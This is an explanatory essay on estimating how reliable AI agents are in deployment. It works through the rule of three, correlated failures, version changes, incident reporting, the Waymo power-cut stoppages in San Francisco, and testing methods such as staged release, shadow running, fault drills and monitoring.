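Suppose an agent attempts the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study once each and completes them all. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate could be much higher. A 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* independent trials, that means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

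*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a complication. They give it for *n* above 30, but it is still close at 26, where it gives 11.5% and the exact bound is 10.9%. An agent with a perfect score on those 26 tasks could therefore have a true failure rate of about one in nine.

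| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Clean trials needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers hold only if somebody would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical side effects, recommends accepting a count of zero only after asking how thoroughly researchers looked. If a company's checks catch only half of all wrong totals, 3,000 reports without a detected error give a bound of about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

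The figure of 4,603 appears in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997). An electricity company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. It planned to test the system on 5,000 simulated emergencies and accept no failures.

Littlewood and Wright asked how much more testing a system needs after it fails and its developers fix the fault. Repeating the original test ignores both the earlier successes and the failure, and a system that repeats it often enough will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody fixes anything. In their calculation, which starts with no prior view of the failure rate, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the number of further failure-free demands required from 4,602 to 5,635. A failure on the 4,602nd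 demand lowers it to 2,033, because the long failure-free run before it still counts as evidence. An agent can likewise pass by luck if a team changes its prompt after every failed test and reports only the first perfect score.

A bound on the failure rate also doesn't predict how long an agent will go without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no view of the failure rate, a period without failures gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also have none. After 3,000 correct reports, such an observer should put the chance of at least one wrong report in the next 3,000 at about half.

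### Repeats, shared causes and updates

The rule of three assumes independent trials from the same source as future use, which agent records seldom provide. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 airline tasks five times. If all 130 runs had succeeded, the rule would put the failure rate below 2.3%, but that bound would hold only if failures were equally likely on every task. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add no information, and the bound for new tasks is still about 11%. The right bound usually lies between these two figures.

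A shared cause of failure can shrink the evidence far more. Suppose an agent produces 100 reports a day for 30 days, all correct. Treated as 3,000 independent trials, they give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the main danger is a day-long database outage, the company has observed only 30 trials, and outages could still occur on up to about 10% of days. If every report fails on those days, the long-run share of failed reports could also be close to 10%.

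A second agent also provides less protection when both agents fail for the same reasons. If two agents each get 5% of reports wrong, both are wrong on 0.25% of reports when their errors are independent, but on 5% when they get the same reports wrong. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs when some inputs are harder than others, so using different models may not remove the problem.

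Updates limit how much evidence a company can collect. If it changes the agent's model, prompt or any of its tools every two weeks, then at 100 reports a day no version produces more than 1,400 reports. Even if none of those reports shows a failure, that version's failure rate can be bounded only at about 1 in 470. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule of three to agent conversations, restarts the count when the mix of tasks changes.

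Discarding all earlier evidence after every small edit may be too strict. In other branches of engineering, designers who change one part of a proven machine can often keep much of the evidence about the rest. But Littlewood and Strigini caution that software has no accepted measure of how similar two versions are, and that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. A company that pools results across versions is therefore assuming that no update made the agent worse. But teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) report that newer models can break an agent's workflow, which has forced some of them to keep older models running alongside the new ones.

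### A study of deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* studies how companies build and check the agents they use. (Its first author, Pan, is not the Pan of the reliability engineering paper.) Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or on trial with real users. They found that reliability was the leading development challenge.

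Companies mostly deal with agents' mistakes by restricting the agents. Of the 60 systems with data on the number of steps, 68% take at most ten before a person intervenes. Of the 31 with data on evaluation, 74% rely on people to check outputs. Some agents can only read data. One, for example, writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Many teams also release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are available.

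These restrictions make field results hard to compare with benchmark scores. Suppose an agent gets 5% of reports wrong and a reviewer catches four in five of those errors. Users then see errors in 1% of reports, a rate that reflects both the agent and the reviewer. If the company removes the reviewer, users will see errors in 5% of reports even though the agent has not changed. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

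The study contains no failure rates, so it can't show how reliable these agents are. The researchers also recruited many participants through their own professional networks and events, and a company that had abandoned its agent was unlikely to take part. The researchers present their findings as evidence of how leading teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### What incident reports leave out

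Incident reports, by contrast, describe particular failures in detail. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Each case shows that a failure can happen and suggests a test for it, but we can't estimate how often such failures happen without knowing how many other customers got correct fare information or how many other reports had sound references.

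The mined tool-server issues behind MCP-Injector have the same gap. Dividing reported incidents by total use would still not give a dependable rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Drug regulators face this problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reporting rates to determine how common a side effect is.

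### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo's cars can recover by asking a person for help, as can many language-model agents that call tools, though the cars are not such agents themselves.

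According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and slow answers contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

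Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) also report the confirmation requests, but both quote Waymo's statement, so they don't confirm the cause independently. At a later city hearing covered in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo officials again said that too many requests for help had caused cars to stop. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* adds that cars may also have stopped because they lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Neither account separates stoppages caused by slow answers from those caused by lost connections.

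According to CBS News, there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. If that count were complete and every case happened at a dark signal, cars got stuck at fewer than 1% of the dark signals they met. An evaluator who scored each crossing separately would have reported a success rate of about 99% on a day when the company had to suspend its service. The 7,000 crossings are also much weaker evidence than they look, because they all came from one power cut and so amount to a single trial of whether the fleet can cope with a citywide outage.

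### When every agent needs help at once

Waymo told the hearing that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. To see how quickly such a system can fail, suppose 70 workers support 800 cars and each answer takes two minutes. The workers can then give 35 answers a minute.

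On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes. That makes about eight requests a minute, so a worker is nearly always free. Now suppose the lights go out and each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. If all the cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, more than twice what the workers can handle. Although each worker still answers as quickly and accurately as before, the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 35 requests a minute. At that point, 350 cars are moving, 450 are standing still, and each request waits about 11 minutes for a worker.

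In practice, some of the taxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as a separate case. KTVU reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

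Software agents can overload their own means of recovery in the same way. Suppose 1,000 agents each need help 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, about ten need help at any moment, and a team that can help 30 at once will almost never fall behind. If all the problems come from one shared database, all 1,000 agents need help together 1% of the time, and none need it otherwise. The average is still ten, but the team can't help 1,000 agents at once.

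Automatic retries can make a shared fault worse. In the experiments by Mazumder and Lia, retrying raised one agent's success on timeouts to 100%, but no other agents were using the tool during each run. If 1,000 agents each retry three times as soon as an overloaded server fails to answer, the server receives 4,000 requests instead of 1,000 and may take longer to recover. Developers can reduce this risk by making each agent wait for a random time before it retries and by limiting the total number of retries across all agents. Fault coverage is measured one fault at a time, so it can't detect this problem. An evaluator has to run many agents against the same failing tool at once to find out whether these precautions work.

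After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but the cars will make more decisions that no person has checked. The change also addresses only one cause of problems that affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing.

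### Evidence a company can gather for itself

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version of an agent a small share of the work and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad version, but the company collects evidence more slowly. If a company handles 10,000 tasks a day and gives the new version 1% of them, the new version takes 30 days to reach 3,000 tasks. At 10% it takes three days, but a serious defect would affect ten times as many customers each day.

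A small rollout can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests during early deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. Those results would not have shown that the procedure would fail when much of the fleet needed it at once. The first users may also differ from later ones, as when a company starts with its own employees, who know what the agent can do and how to phrase a request.

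In *shadow running*, the new agent works only on copies of real requests, so it can't harm customers. The requests and their mix are real, which no benchmark can guarantee, but the company can't see how customers or outside systems would have responded to the agent. The company can compare the agent's results with those of the person or approved agent who did the work, but matching results aren't proof of a correct answer. If both receive only half of a sales table, for example, they may report the same wrong total.

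Both methods rely on faults that occur on their own. In a *fault drill*, the company deliberately causes one, for example by disconnecting a database for ten minutes while engineers stand ready to restore it. Unlike a benchmark, a drill tests the real scaffold, with its real retry settings, and the people who respond to alarms. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor quoted by Cyprus Mail, argues that after the Waymo stoppages, regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. A drill could provide part of that proof by sending the remote workers as many requests as an earthquake might produce. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in the same article that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A drill could also test those backups.

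A company can only drill for faults it has thought of and can safely reverse. Staff who know a drill is coming may respond faster than they would to a real fault at night. A drill shows how well the system copes with a fault but not how often the fault occurs.

*Monitoring* continues after the full release and is the only one of these methods that follows the agent through later changes. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking tool errors, human overrides and cases where the agent declines to answer. These signals can miss silent faults, so someone also has to check a random sample of ordinary results. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* have a second model rate its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. If the experts find no errors in 300 randomly chosen high-confidence answers, the error rate among such answers is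 probably below 1%. For some tasks, people can't tell until later whether an answer was right. The mistakes of one AI agent used in insurance were discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

Clustered failures can make monitoring results look more certain than they are. In the Californian data, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2% a month. An analysis that treated disengagements as independent found weak evidence of progress, but when Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, and both trends could still be distinguished from no change after the correction. Even a real fall in disengagements would be limited evidence of safety, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone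 taking over.

Monitoring also improves a system less as time goes on, because developers find and fix the common faults first and the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold while its total testing time increased almost twelvefold.

A company can check these sources against one another with the formula for success in use. Suppose shadow runs show that an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks when its tools work, monitoring shows that 2% of tasks meet an explicit fault, and drills show that the agent succeeds on 60% of those. The expected success rate is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 94%. If experts then check 1,000 randomly chosen results and find that only 90% are right, something that the logs and drills missed is causing failures, and silent faults would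 be worth checking first.
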